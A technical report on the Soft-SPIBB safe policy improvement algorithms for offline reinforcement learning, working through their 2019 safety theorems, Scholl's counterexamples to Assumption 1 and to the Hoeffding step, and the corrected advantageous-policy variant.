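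Nadjahi and colleagues give a running time of O(|S||A|²) for the greedy improvement step. The procedure visits every state, takes each action as a donor once, and searches all the actions for the best receiver. With 50 states and 4 actions, |S||A|² is only 800. The code adds a factor of log|A| because it re-sorts the receivers for every donor, while the printed version only looks for the best one.

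In the worst case, the number of steps the simplex method takes to solve the linear program grows exponentially with the program's size, although in practice the growth is usually polynomial and sometimes linear. Each program is small, with about three constraints per action, but the algorithm has to solve one for every state in every round.

Nadjahi and colleagues measured the average time to convergence on a gridworld while varying the number of actions. The time for Exact-Soft-SPIBB grew linearly with the number of actions. Approx-Soft-SPIBB was much faster, taking about twice as long as plain optimisation on M̂ and less time than Π_b-SPIBB. They concluded that the exact version did not perform well enough to justify its extra computation time, and used the approximate one for the rest of their analysis.

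### Stopping after one round

Nadjahi and colleagues also tested "1-step" versions of both algorithms, which stop after the first improvement. They did this because one of their two safety theorems covers only advantageous policies, whose actions have an average value at least as high as the baseline's when both are measured with the baseline's action values.

Scholl spells out why the number of rounds matters for this condition. In the first round, Q_0 is the baseline's action value in M̂, and the improvement step maximises exactly that quantity, so the result is advantageous in M̂. In the second round the step maximises the action values of the new policy instead, and nothing ensures that its result still scores well on the baseline's. (Scholl also found that the theorem needs a different estimate of the baseline's values, so even the 1-step versions fall outside its corrected form.)

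Stopping early can give a worse policy, because Q_0 assumes that the baseline takes over after the next action. Suppose that going right ends an episode with a reward of 0.5, while going left leads to a junction with two exits, worth 1 and 0. The baseline picks the good exit only one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.09 under the baseline, so the first round moves probability towards going right. It also moves probability towards the good exit at the junction, which can raise the value of going left to as much as 0.9, but only a second round can take this into account.

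More data does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the errors, which lets the 1-step version move even more probability to the wrong side. In the 2019 benchmark, the 1-step version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed worse than the full algorithm on larger datasets and was no safer in practice.

### The algorithms of 2018

At a workshop in 2018, Nadjahi and colleagues had presented four greedy algorithms for the same constraint. The simplest, Soft-SPIBB-max-Q, tries to move all the probability in a state to the action a* with the highest estimated value. The cost of this move is

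E = (1 − π_b(a*|s)) · e(s,a*) + Σ_{a≠a*} π_b(a|s) · e(s,a)

E is the amount of budget the whole move would require. If E fits within the budget, the algorithm makes the whole move. Otherwise, it makes the same fraction of the move for every action. That fraction is the budget divided by E, which uses the budget exactly.

In the four-action state, a* is a4 and E is 2.425. With a budget of 0.6, the algorithm moves about a quarter of each other action's probability to a4. The resulting policy is roughly (0.34, 0.30, 0.08, 0.29), with a gain of 0.55, well below the 0.81 of the greedy transfer. The algorithm uses the whole budget to raise the probability of a4, the action with the fewest samples, almost sixfold.

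Nadjahi and colleagues point out two drawbacks of max-Q. If the action with the highest estimated value has a large error, little probability moves, even though moving it to other actions could have used the budget better. And since the probabilities of all the other actions shrink by the same fraction, a single action with a large error limits how much the rest can shrink. Their second algorithm, Soft-SPIBB-sort-Q, addresses both drawbacks by sorting the donors and choosing receivers by value per unit of error. In their gridworld tests, it did better than max-Q on average and in the worst 1% of runs with a moderate budget.

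The other two algorithms, max-Q-λe and sort-Q-λe, subtract λ · e(s,a) from each estimated value Q_k(s,a) before they redistribute the probability. Nadjahi and colleagues reasoned that there is usually a good reason when a decent baseline avoids an action, so a high estimate for a rarely chosen action is suspect. With λ = 1, the values in the example become 0.5, 1.5, 2.2 and 2.0, and a3 replaces a4 as the best action.

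Scholl and colleagues later sorted safe methods into those that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and those that restrict the choice of policies. The λe variants do both. Their penalty is a rough approximation of a lower confidence bound, which Nadjahi and colleagues considered hard to compute properly. A lower bound on the baseline's action values would subtract e_Q times V_max, the maximum of the value function. In Nadjahi and colleagues' gridworld, where reaching the goal earns 100 points, setting λ = 1 lowers the value of an action with a single sample by only about 3 points. Even so, sort-Q-λe had the best average performance of the four at ε = 2.

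The 2019 paper kept sort-Q without the penalty, renamed it Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and added the linear program as an exact counterpart. In the published code, the option for Approx-Soft-SPIBB is still called "Soft_SPIBB_sort_Q".

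## The safety guarantee claimed in 2019

In their 2018 workshop paper, Nadjahi and colleagues claimed only that their algorithms were safe in experiments. The 2019 paper added two safety theorems. Theorem 1 gives a simple bound but covers only advantageous policies. Theorem 2 drops that condition, but it requires an assumption about the data and gives a much weaker bound. The paper's abstract calls the method "provably-safe", and its introduction adds that the guarantees hold "under some assumptions".

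### The value gap as a sum of one-step gains

Both theorems start from an identity that compares two policies in the same decision process, often called the performance difference lemma. Let g(s) be the gain from letting the new policy π make one decision in s and the baseline make all later ones:

g(s) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) · Q^π_b(s,a)

Let D(s) = V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) be the full gap between the two policies. If π keeps acting after the first decision, the gap is this one-step gain plus the discounted gap at the next state:

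D(s) = g(s) + γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) D(s′)

Substituting this equation into itself over and over leaves a sum of one-step gains, each discounted by its delay. Grouping them by state gives the identity:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d^π(s′|s) · g(s′)

Here d^π(s′|s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when π starts in s, where a visit after t turns counts as γ^t. These discounted visits sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) over all states. Nadjahi and colleagues derive the same result with matrices.

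A new policy's total gain over the baseline is the sum of its one-step gains, each weighted by how often the new policy reaches that state. On the river, the best policy's one-step gain over the boatman's is 0.0895 upstream and 0.0269 at the edge. Starting upstream, the best policy makes 2.37 discounted visits upstream and 7.63 at the edge. The total gain is therefore 2.37 × 0.0895 + 7.63 × 0.0269 = 0.417, which matches the difference between the two policies' values upstream.

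The identity also holds with the roles of the policies exchanged:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d^π_b(s′|s) Σ_a (π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)) · Q^π(s′,a)

Theorem 2 relies on this version, which uses the baseline's visits and the new policy's action values. Theorem 1 relies on the original version.

### Theorem 1: a bound for advantageous policies

From here on, a hat marks a quantity computed in the estimated model M̂. A policy is advantageous in M̂ if, in every state,

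Σ_a π(a|s) · Q̂^π_b(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π_b(a|s) · Q̂^π_b(s,a)

Theorem 1 states that if a policy is advantageous in M̂ and satisfies the budget constraint with the error function e_Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every state,

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εV_max / (1 − γ)

The argument splits each one-step gain into an estimated part and an error. The estimated part is never negative because the policy is advantageous. The budget limits the error to εV_max in any state. Discounted state visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most εV_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2V_max.

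Nadjahi and colleagues called the advantage condition "a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions". Their full algorithms can violate it after the first round. In the earlier junction example, the second round can move probability to the left turn, which has the lower value under the baseline. The resulting policy may perform very well, but it is not advantageous, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

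The authors reported that they could not prove a more general bound with e_Q. One obstacle is that e_Q bounds errors only in the action values of the baseline policy, which was fixed before anyone collected the data, and not in those of the new policy, which depends on the data. Theorem 2 therefore uses the larger error function e_P, which bounds the errors of the model itself and so can support statements about any policy evaluated in that model.

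### Assumption 1: the error of the next pair

Theorem 2 also needs a condition that the 2019 paper calls Assumption 1. It requires a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair (s,a),

Σ_s′,a′ e_P(s′,a′) · π_b(a′|s′) · P(s′|s,a) ≤ κ · e_P(s,a)

The product π_b(a′|s′) · P(s′|s,a) is the probability that (s′,a′) follows (s,a) when the baseline chooses the next action. The left side is therefore the expected error of the next pair, as Scholl and colleagues point out. The inequality limits it to κ times the error of the current pair.

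For a given problem and δ, a pair's e_P depends only on its count, so this is a condition on how the data are spread. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below 1.053, so the next pair's expected error can be at most about 5% larger than the current pair's. If all possible next pairs had the same count, that count would have to be more than 90% of the current pair's.

κ also cannot be less than 1 in a process that never ends. No pair has a smaller error than the pair with the most samples, so the expected error after that pair is at least as large as its own. At γ = 0.95, this leaves only the range from 1 to 1.053.

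Scholl found no justification for the condition in the paper and showed that it does not hold in general. It would also be hard to check in an application, because it involves the unknown true transition probabilities. The condition does have some intuitive appeal, since data that contain a state-action pair many times should also contain many samples of the pairs that usually follow it.

### Lemma 1: keeping errors from compounding

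The assumption enters the argument through Lemma 1, which bounds the error in the new policy's own action values. For any policy that satisfies the budget constraint with e_P, the lemma states that

|Q^π(s,a) − Q̂^π(s,a)| ≤ ( e_P(s,a) / (1 − κγ) + γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − κγ)) ) · V_max

The proof evaluates π twice in parallel, once in the true process and once in M̂. Both evaluations start with all action values at zero and repeatedly apply the equation that computes an action value from the values one turn later. The proof shows by induction that the difference between them never exceeds the bound. It holds at the start, when the difference is zero. Suppose it holds after t updates. The next update gives

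Q_{t+1}(s,a) − Q̂_{t+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) − R̂(s,a)
+ γ Σ_s′,a′ Q̂_t(s′,a′) · π(a′|s′) · (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a))
+ γ Σ_s′,a′ (Q_t(s′,a′) − Q̂_t(s′,a′)) · π(a′|s′) · P(s′|s,a)

The errors in the reward and the transition probabilities of (s,a) together contribute at most e_P(s,a) · (R_max + γV_max), where R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The proof replaces this bound with e_P(s,a) · V_max, which requires V_max to be R_max/(1 − γ), even if no return is that large. In the 2019 benchmark, where the only reward in an episode is a 1 at its end, this makes V_max 20 instead of 1.

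The last line of the equation contains the errors inherited from the next pair. By the induction hypothesis, they depend on the average of e_P(s′,a′) under the new policy. The proof splits this average into the baseline's average and the effect of the policy change. The budget limits the effect of the change to ε. Collecting the terms gives

|Q_{t+1}(s,a) − Q̂_{t+1}(s,a)| ≤ V_max · [ e_P(s,a) + γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − κγ)) + (γ / (1 − κγ)) · Σ_s′,a′ e_P(s′,a′) · π_b(a′|s′) · P(s′|s,a) ]

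The proof needs Assumption 1 here because the remaining sum contains the errors of other pairs, which could be far larger than e_P(s,a). Under the assumption, the sum can be replaced with κ · e_P(s,a). Since 1 + κγ/(1 − κγ) = 1/(1 − κγ), the right side becomes the bound assumed at the start of the step, which completes the induction. As the updates repeat indefinitely, the two sets of values converge to Q^π and Q̂^π, which proves the lemma.

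The assumption is needed because an error in the value of one pair affects the values of all the pairs that lead to it. If the expected error grows by at most a factor of κ per turn, then after t turns it is at most κ^t · e_P(s,a), and discounting reduces this bound to (κγ)^t · e_P(s,a). The sum of these bounds over all turns is finite only if κγ is below 1, so κ must be less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, the sum is 20 times the current error for κ = 1 and 400 times for κ = 1.05.

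Without the assumption, a proof could replace every later error with the largest error in the data. Laroche and colleagues had already considered such a bound, by Petrik and colleagues. It was trivial in all their experiments because the largest error would have been 2, the maximum for e_P. Their own proof for Π_b-SPIBB avoids this problem by treating any stretch of copied baseline actions as part of the well-sampled action before it, so only pairs above the cutoff contribute errors. The same argument does not apply to Soft-SPIBB because it also changes the probabilities of poorly sampled actions.

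(Lemma 1 uses the bounds on transitions and rewards together. Scholl notes that nothing guarantees that the paper's separate error bounds all hold at once. If each may fail with probability δ, the argument as written ensures only a probability of 1 − 2δ that both hold.)

### Theorem 2: a bound for the full algorithms

Under Assumption 1, Theorem 2 states that any policy that satisfies the constraint with e_P has, in every state and with probability at least 1 − δ,

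V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ V̂^π(s) − V̂^π_b(s) − 2·‖d^π_b(·|s) − d̂^π_b(·|s)‖₁·V_max − (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)) · εV_max

The right side is the estimated gain minus two terms. The estimated gain is the improvement over the baseline measured in M̂. The visit term depends on the L1 distance between the baseline's discounted visits in the true process and in M̂, and the budget term is proportional to ε.

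The proof takes the exchanged version of the identity and replaces the true action values and visits with their estimates plus errors. The estimates alone give the estimated gain. Each unit of error in the visits changes the gain by at most 2·V_max, because the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities sum to at most 2 and no action value exceeds V_max. Lemma 1 bounds the errors in the action values, and the two parts of its bound contribute ε/(1 − κγ) and 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − κγ)) per visit. Their sum, multiplied by the 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, gives the budget term.

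The theorem requires only that the policy satisfy the budget constraint, not that it be the best policy within the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore apply it to the greedy Approx-Soft-SPIBB as well as to the exact algorithm.

Later restatements of the guarantee contain a misprint. Scholl put a plus sign before the visit term, which the 2019 proof subtracts as an error term, and compared the visits of π and π_b in a single process. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated both changes. With a plus sign, a larger difference in visits would improve the guarantee.

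### How much Theorem 2 would guarantee

Even if Assumption 1 held, the bound would be very weak. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the budget term is

1.95 / (0.05² · 0.05) · εV_max = 15,600·εV_max

Theorem 1 limits the corresponding loss to 20·εV_max, which is 0.2·V_max when ε = 0.01. For the same ε, the budget term alone is 156·V_max. Two policies' values can never differ by more than 2·V_max, so a guarantee of this size excludes no possible loss. The 156·V_max figure assumes κ = 1, the most favourable case for a process that never ends. At κ = 1.05, the factor multiplying εV_max in the budget term rises from 15,600 to 312,000.

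The comparison gets worse when both theorems cover the same set of policies. In the earlier 50-state problem, ε must then be 2.6 times as large under e_P as under e_Q, which makes the budget term about 2,000 times the loss in Theorem 1.

Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 2 includes the estimated gain, so its right side could in principle be positive, which would guarantee a real improvement. Reducing ε does not make this easier, because it also reduces the possible gain. By the identity, the estimated gain is at most 20·εV_max/e_min, where e_min is the smallest error of any state-action pair. For the right side to be positive, the gain must exceed 15,600·εV_max, which is possible only if e_min is below 1/780. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this would require more than 50 million samples of at least one pair.

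Separately, the visit term makes the theorem allow for a loss even when the policy has not changed. With ε = 0, the new policy must equal the baseline, so the true loss, the estimated gain and the budget term are all zero, but the visit term remains. It remains because a step in the proof replaces the total change in action probabilities with its upper limit of 2. Using the actual total change, which is easy to compute, would make the term zero when the policy stays the same.

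Nadjahi and colleagues bound the visit distance separately:

‖d^π_b(·|s) − d̂^π_b(·|s)‖₁ ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N(s)) · log(2^|S| / δ) )

Here N(s) is the number of recorded transitions that start in s. With 50 states, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, reducing the visit term to 0.1·V_max would take about 12 million such transitions. The proof of this bound is also doubtful. It uses an inequality for the frequencies observed in independent draws, but the visits in M̂ come from its estimated transition probabilities, including those of every state the baseline reaches later.

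The authors acknowledge in a remark that Theorem 2 has one weakness, a cubic dependence on the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of turns over which rewards still matter. One factor of the horizon comes from adding up the visits, another from how the policy change accumulates in Lemma 1, and the last from 1/(1 − κγ) when κ is close to 1. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.975 doubles the horizon from 20 to 40 turns and raises the factor in the budget term from 15,600 to 126,400.

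For Π_b-SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues had proved a bound that grows only linearly with the horizon if V_max stays fixed:

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N_∧) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ) ) − (V̂^π(s_0) − V̂^π_b(s_0))

Here s_0 is the initial state, and the square root is the value of e_P for a pair with exactly N_∧ samples. At γ = 0.95, the theorem multiplies this error by 80·V_max. The matching Soft-SPIBB budget is twice this error, so the budget term in Theorem 2 would be 31,200·V_max times the error, or 390 times as large.

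Nadjahi and colleagues defend the weaker bound by arguing that it lets the algorithm search safely over more policies "when using tighter error functions". The theorem allows any error function that correctly bounds the model's errors, and a tighter one would permit larger policy changes for the same ε. But a tighter function would leave the factor of 15,600 unchanged, and it would also have to satisfy Assumption 1. They also argue that Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in their experiments, both on average and in the worst runs. This result supports using the algorithm but does not tighten the theorem's bound.

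## Why the 2019 guarantee fails

Theorem 2 would give only a weak guarantee even if Assumption 1 held. Scholl showed in 2021 that the assumption fails in ordinary problems, and that the proof of Theorem 1 applies a statistical inequality to the wrong estimate. Scholl and colleagues published both objections in 2022. Together, these errors leave all the 2019 algorithms, including the 1-step versions, without a valid safety proof.

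In their appendix, Nadjahi and colleagues refer to a discussion of Assumption 1 in the main text, but the main text only states the assumption.

Assumption 1 is easier to check as a bound on a ratio. For every state-action pair, the expected error of the next pair under the baseline policy, divided by the pair's own error, must stay below 1/γ.

### Pairs missing from the data

Suppose the data contain (s,a) but lack one of the pairs that can follow it. The formula for e_P gives the missing pair an infinite error. This makes the expected error of the next pair infinite, however small the chance of reaching the missing pair, so no finite κ is large enough.

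Scholl notes that this happens in almost every experiment until the dataset is large enough to cover all the pairs. If a next pair has a 1% chance of following (s,a) and can't be reached any other way, there is a 37% chance that it is still missing after 100 visits to (s,a). In the Random MDPs benchmark, the set of randomly generated 50-state problems from the 2019 paper, each pair leads to four possible next states with four actions each, and every next pair that the baseline might take would have to appear in the data.

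The rule that unseen actions keep their baseline probability does not help here. Assumption 1 is about the actions the baseline takes, and the new policy still takes the unseen action as often as the baseline did.

One can avoid this case by collecting data until every reachable pair has appeared, or by capping the error of unseen pairs at 2, the most that e_P ever has to cover. Theorem 2 permits this cap. Scholl considers both remedies and gives a second counterexample that still holds despite them.

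### One state that leads to several others

Let state 0 have a single action, which leads to each of the states 1 to n with probability 1/n. These states also have one action each, so the baseline is the only possible policy and the notation can omit actions. The data contain N visits to state 0 and N_i ≥ 1 visits to each state i, where the N_i sum to N.

The error of state 0 is c/√N and that of state i is c/√N_i. The constant c contains the logarithm from the formula for e_P and is the same for all of them, so it cancels in the ratio:

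ratio = √N · (1/n) Σ_i 1/√N_i

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several points is at least the function's value at their average. The function 1/√x is convex for positive x, and the average of the N_i is N/n. Therefore

(1/n) Σ_i 1/√N_i ≥ 1/√(N/n) = √n / √N

Multiplying by √N shows that the ratio is at least √n. Assumption 1 fails whenever √n is at least 1/γ. (The thesis proves the same inequality by calculus, and Scholl and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality twice, to 1/x and to √x.)

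Suppose γ = 0.95, n = 2 and state 0 has 100 visits. If the visits split evenly, each of the two next states has 50 samples, and the ratio is √(100/50) = 1.41. So κ would have to be at least 1.41, but it must stay below 1.053. An uneven split makes the ratio larger, for example 1.44 with 60 and 40 visits. More data does not lower the ratio. With 10,000 visits, all three errors are a tenth as large, so the ratio for an even split is still 1.41.

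Two next states are enough for any discount factor γ above 0.707, and five are enough at γ = 0.5. For every γ, some number n of next states is enough. The inequality holds for every dataset that contains each state at least once, so requiring the assumption only with high probability would not help. Choosing a different δ would not help either, because δ is part of the constant that cancels.

The ratio is high because visits to state 0 are split among the states that follow, and no other route leads to those states. Scholl and colleagues point out that a problem need not have exactly this structure. It may be enough that one state-action pair gives the only access to many others.

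The baseline's own randomness divides the counts in the same way. Suppose a pair always leads to the same new state, where the baseline takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%. After 1,000 visits, the two next pairs have about 900 and 100 samples, and the ratio is

0.9 · √(1000/900) + 0.1 · √(1000/100) = 1.26

At γ = 0.95, the ratio would be low enough only if the baseline took one of the two actions at least 99.7% of the time. Such a baseline would produce very little data about the other action, which the algorithm needs to learn about.

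Scholl's cap of 2 applies only to pairs with no samples. In the 50-state problem with δ = 1, a pair with one sample has an e_P of 9.0, so it counts as less well known than a pair with none. Capping every error at 2 would be more consistent. Assumption 1 would then also hold when the data are so scarce that every error equals 2 and every ratio equals 1, but errors that large give no information about the model. In the example with 100 visits and δ = 0.05, e_P is 0.37 for state 0 and 0.52 for the other two, so neither cap changes anything.

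### Problems without end states

In the basic version of the counterexample, states 1 to n end the episode. A defender of the assumption could object that these states should have zero error, because an end state has no actions or future rewards and so nothing to estimate. The expected error after state 0 would then also be zero.

The objection no longer applies if each of the n states has an action that leads to a common end state. The program then has to estimate a transition and a reward for each state i from its N_i samples, and the calculation for state 0 stays the same. In Scholl's own variant, the only action in states 1 to n returns to state 0, and the process never ends.

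The simplified river from the first section has no end states either, and nobody designed it to break the assumption. If the boatman follows the baseline for 10,000 turns, the average counts in the long run give these errors (with δ = 0.05):

| Pair | Visits | e_P | Expected e_P of next pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, paddle | 7,168 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 1.43 |
| Edge, drift | 796 | 0.127 | 0.076 | 0.60 |
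| Upstream, drift | 1,832 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.61 |
| Upstream, paddle | 204 | 0.252 | 0.101 | 0.40 |

With γ = 0.9, the ratio must be below 1.11. Three of the pairs meet this condition easily. Paddling at the edge does not, because it is by far the most common pair and the pairs that follow it have, on average, fewer samples. The ratios do not depend on the number of turns, so a longer record would not help. On this river the assumption holds only for discount factors below 0.70.

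The most common pair makes the limit 1/γ hard to meet in general, especially when γ is close to 1, because the limit is then close to 1 too. If the limit were exactly 1 and the process never ended, this pair, which has the smallest error, could be followed only by pairs with the same error, and the same would be true of each of those pairs. Every pair that the baseline can reach from there would therefore need the same count. A baseline that prefers some actions to others could produce such data only by chance.

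### The test on random problems

Scholl also checked the assumption on the Random MDPs benchmark, where Nadjahi and colleagues had tested their algorithms. For each dataset, he counted how many of the roughly 200 pairs violate the inequality for every permitted κ. He varied the number of trajectories up to 10,000, five times the maximum in the 2019 experiments. He also varied the strength of the baseline, on a scale where 0 is a policy that picks actions at random and 1 is the optimal policy.

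At γ = 0.95, with infinite errors for unseen pairs, every pair failed in nearly all settings. The exception was a weak baseline (strength 0.1) with at least 200 trajectories, where the number of failures slowly fell to about 50. (The thesis prints the symbol for the capped error here, apparently by mistake, since it later gives different results for the capped version.) A weak baseline probably helps because it tries all the actions fairly often, so fewer pairs are unseen.

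With the capped error, far fewer pairs failed, and the number fell further with more data and stronger baselines, but never below 30. At γ = 0.7, where the ratio may go up to 1.43, at least 10 pairs still failed for every dataset size and every baseline. Scholl's plot for this case comes from a single random seed, and he advises against reading much into the exact numbers. The proof of Lemma 1 uses the inequality at every pair, so a single failure invalidates it.

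Scholl and colleagues later reported that, for discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at all pairs. A reward ten turns away counts for 0.6% of an immediate one at γ = 0.6, and for 60% at the benchmark's γ of 0.95. The search cannot rule out that a favourable case exists. But anyone using Theorem 2 would need the assumption to hold for their own problem, and it failed throughout the range of discount factors that suit long tasks.

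### Hoeffding's inequality and the estimated model

Theorem 1 does not use Assumption 1, so these counterexamples do not affect it. Its flaw is in the proof that e_Q bounds the error in the baseline's action values.

In their 2019 appendix, Nadjahi and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the baseline's action value in M̂, with N(s,a) as the number of samples. The inequality requires an average of N(s,a) independent samples, but the program computes this value by solving a system of equations that contains the estimated transitions and rewards of every state-action pair the baseline may reach later. Its accuracy therefore also depends on the counts of those pairs, and its expected value may differ from the true value.

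A small example makes the second point concrete. A machine pays 1 each turn and then breaks down with probability 0.5, which ends the process. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.5) = 1.82. Suppose the data contain two independent turns. The machine survived neither, one or both of them, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the values in M̂ are 1, 1.82 and 10. Their average is 3.66, twice the true value. The estimated survival rate is right on average, but the value is not a linear function of it, and the one lucky case in four raises the mean. (Two samples are too few for e_Q to exclude any of these values, so the example does not break the bound. It only rules out the reason given for it.)

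The inequality does cover the Monte Carlo estimate, the average of the observed returns, because each return has the true action value as its expected value. It also requires the returns to be independent, and they may not be. If the same state-action pair occurs twice in one episode, h turns apart, the earlier return equals the rewards in between plus γ^h times the later return, so the two returns consist mostly of the same rewards when h is small.

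In their 2018 workshop paper, Nadjahi and colleagues introduced the smaller error function by noting that the bounds are tighter with a Monte Carlo estimator of the baseline's action values. They claimed no safety theorem there, so no guarantee depended on the difference between that estimator and the values in M̂. A year later, they used the same formula in a proof about the values in M̂.

Scholl says that he does not know how to apply the inequality to the values in M̂, but he does not claim that the bound is false for them. In practice, M̂ often gives the better estimate because it combines data from every trajectory that reaches a state, while the Monte Carlo estimate uses only what happened after the state-action pair itself. However, a proof for M̂ would have to track the model's errors through all the later pairs, and Assumption 1 was meant to control those errors.

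The bound also has a smaller fault in its scale. The 2019 paper defines V_max as the maximum of the value function, which is a maximum over expected returns, but Hoeffding's inequality needs the range of the individual returns. For a bet that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance, the value is 0, so a bound scaled by the largest value would allow no error, even after a single observation. The definition of V_max used so far in this report, the largest possible absolute return, avoids this problem.

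Scholl also questions a step that uses Hölder's inequality to combine the errors with the discounted visits, and gives a separate lemma for it. The original step was sound, because for a row vector his lemma uses the same norm as the original proof and so confirms the 2019 inequality.

### Why the 1-step versions lose their proof

Theorem 1 was meant to cover the 1-step versions, whose policies are advantageous in M̂. But when the proof uses the Monte Carlo estimate, the policy has to be advantageous according to that estimate instead, which the 1-step versions never compute.

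The two estimates can disagree about which action is better. Suppose a state has two actions, a and b. Action a leads to a second state, where the only action ends the episode with a reward of 1 or 0. Action b ends the episode immediately with a reward of 0.5. The data contain four uses of action a, one of which led to a reward of 1. They also contain 96 visits to the second state by other routes, 71 of which led to a reward of 1.

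With γ = 0.95, the Monte Carlo estimate for a is 0.95 · 1/4 = 0.24. M̂ uses all 100 visits to the second state and gives 0.95 · 72/100 = 0.68. Both estimates give 0.5 for b. The 1-step version therefore moves probability from b to a. Moving 0.1 raises the average value by 0.018 according to M̂ and lowers it by 0.026 according to the Monte Carlo estimate. The new policy is advantageous only according to M̂, so the theorem does not apply to it.

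M̂ is almost certainly right in this example, since its estimate for the second state uses 25 times as many observations. The 1-step version makes a sensible choice here, but the theorem does not cover it.

The full algorithms were outside Theorem 1 from the start, so the failure of Assumption 1 removes the only guarantee they had.

### The difference between unproven and unsafe

Scholl and colleagues conclude that both Soft-SPIBB algorithms are "not provably safe". This means that the published proofs do not establish safety, though the algorithms may still satisfy the bounds. A counterexample would be a problem, a baseline and a budget for which more than a share δ of the datasets lead to a loss larger than the theorem allows. Neither the thesis nor the two 2022 papers contain one.

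The counterexample to Assumption 1 does not violate the guarantee itself. It has a single action in every state, so every policy is the baseline and the loss is always zero. The errors also stay well within the bound in Lemma 1. With an even split between two next states and one further step to the end, the error in the value of state 0 is at most 1 + 0.95 · 1.41 ≈ 2.3 times e_P(0) · V_max, while the bound is 20 times e_P(0) · V_max even with κ = 1. The assumption can therefore fail where the bound still holds, because it restricts the errors one step at a time and does not account for how soon the process ends.

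The experiments cannot settle the question either, because the bounds are so loose that no policy could violate them at the budgets tested. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, every policy satisfies the inequality in Theorem 2 once ε exceeds about 0.0003. At ε = 0.1, the smallest budget in the 2019 experiment script, even Theorem 1 allows the largest possible loss.

The experiments do measure how the algorithms behave, and Scholl agrees with Nadjahi and colleagues in his thesis that the original algorithms perform well, particularly in terms of safety. The failed proofs matter little to a user who is content with good results on test problems, but someone who must state in advance how likely a bad outcome is, for a gas turbine for example, cannot take that probability from the 2019 theorems.

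The objections do not affect Π_b-SPIBB, because its proof uses neither Assumption 1 nor e_Q. Scholl and colleagues still list Π_b-SPIBB as provably safe.

### Later work that repeated the claim

The condition attached to the guarantee was easy to miss. The 2019 paper's conclusion claims "proofs of safety" for Approx-Soft-SPIBB without mentioning any assumption. Scholl and colleagues name two works from 2020 that repeated the claim, one by Leurent and one by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had also co-written the 2019 paper.

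The second of these, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, says that the Soft-SPIBB bound holds "under some assumptions" but does not state them where it describes the method. It also notes that the cubic dependence on the horizon looks too pessimistic, since the experimental results suggest a linear one. The paper then builds on the guarantee for cases where the baseline is unknown, as when the data come from human decisions, and must be estimated from the frequencies of the recorded actions.

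Its main theorem applies to any algorithm that loses at most ζ with probability 1 − δ when it knows the baseline. With an estimated baseline, such an algorithm loses at most ζ plus an extra term, with a slightly lower probability. The extra term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. The failure of the 2019 proofs does not contradict this theorem, but it leaves Soft-SPIBB without a proven ζ. The paper lists formal safety bounds for both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB among its contributions, but given Scholl's objections, only Π_b-SPIBB has the proven ζ that the theorem requires.

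## The corrected algorithm and its proof

Scholl repaired Theorem 1 by replacing the baseline's action values in M̂ with the Monte Carlo estimate. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this estimate if the returns are independent. He then added a condition to the improvement step so the theorem covers the policies the algorithm produces, even after many rounds. Scholl and colleagues call the greedy version Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, with "Adv" for "advantageous".

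### Advantageous according to the observed returns

Let G_1, …, G_n be the discounted returns observed after n uses of action a in state s. The Monte Carlo estimate is their average:

Q_D(s,a) = (1/n) Σ_i G_i

Let G_max be the largest possible absolute return, which the earlier formulas called V_max. If the returns for each pair are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all pairs at once,

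|Q^π_b(s,a) − Q_D(s,a)| ≤ e_Q(s,a) · G_max

The count inside e_Q is now n, the number of returns in the average. A policy is advantageous in the new sense if, in every state,

Σ_a Q_D(s,a) · π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q_D(s,a) · π_b(a|s)

Each improvement step still maximises the average action value in M̂ within the budget, with the inequality above as an additional constraint. The algorithm computes Q_D once, before the first round, so the inequality is linear in its only unknowns, the probabilities π(a|s). The exact version, Adv-Exact-Soft-SPIBB, therefore adds only one constraint to the linear program for each state. The baseline satisfies this constraint with equality, so the linear program always has a solution.

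A state-action pair that never appears in the data has no Monte Carlo estimate, but the program can use any number in its place. The pair's infinite error fixes its probability at the baseline's value, so it contributes equally to both sides of the inequality whatever that number is.

For the 1-step versions, a simpler repair is to maximise the average of Q_D instead of Q_0. The baseline is one of the candidates, so the best candidate scores at least as well as the baseline on Q_D. Scholl found no clear way to extend this repair to further rounds without losing this property, so the full algorithm has a separate constraint.

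### When the two estimates disagree

In a state with only two actions, a and b, the new condition reduces to

(π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) · (Q_D(s,a) − Q_D(s,b)) ≥ 0

The algorithm may move probability only towards the action with the higher average return in the data. If the other action has the higher value in M̂, the policy stays at the baseline in that state.

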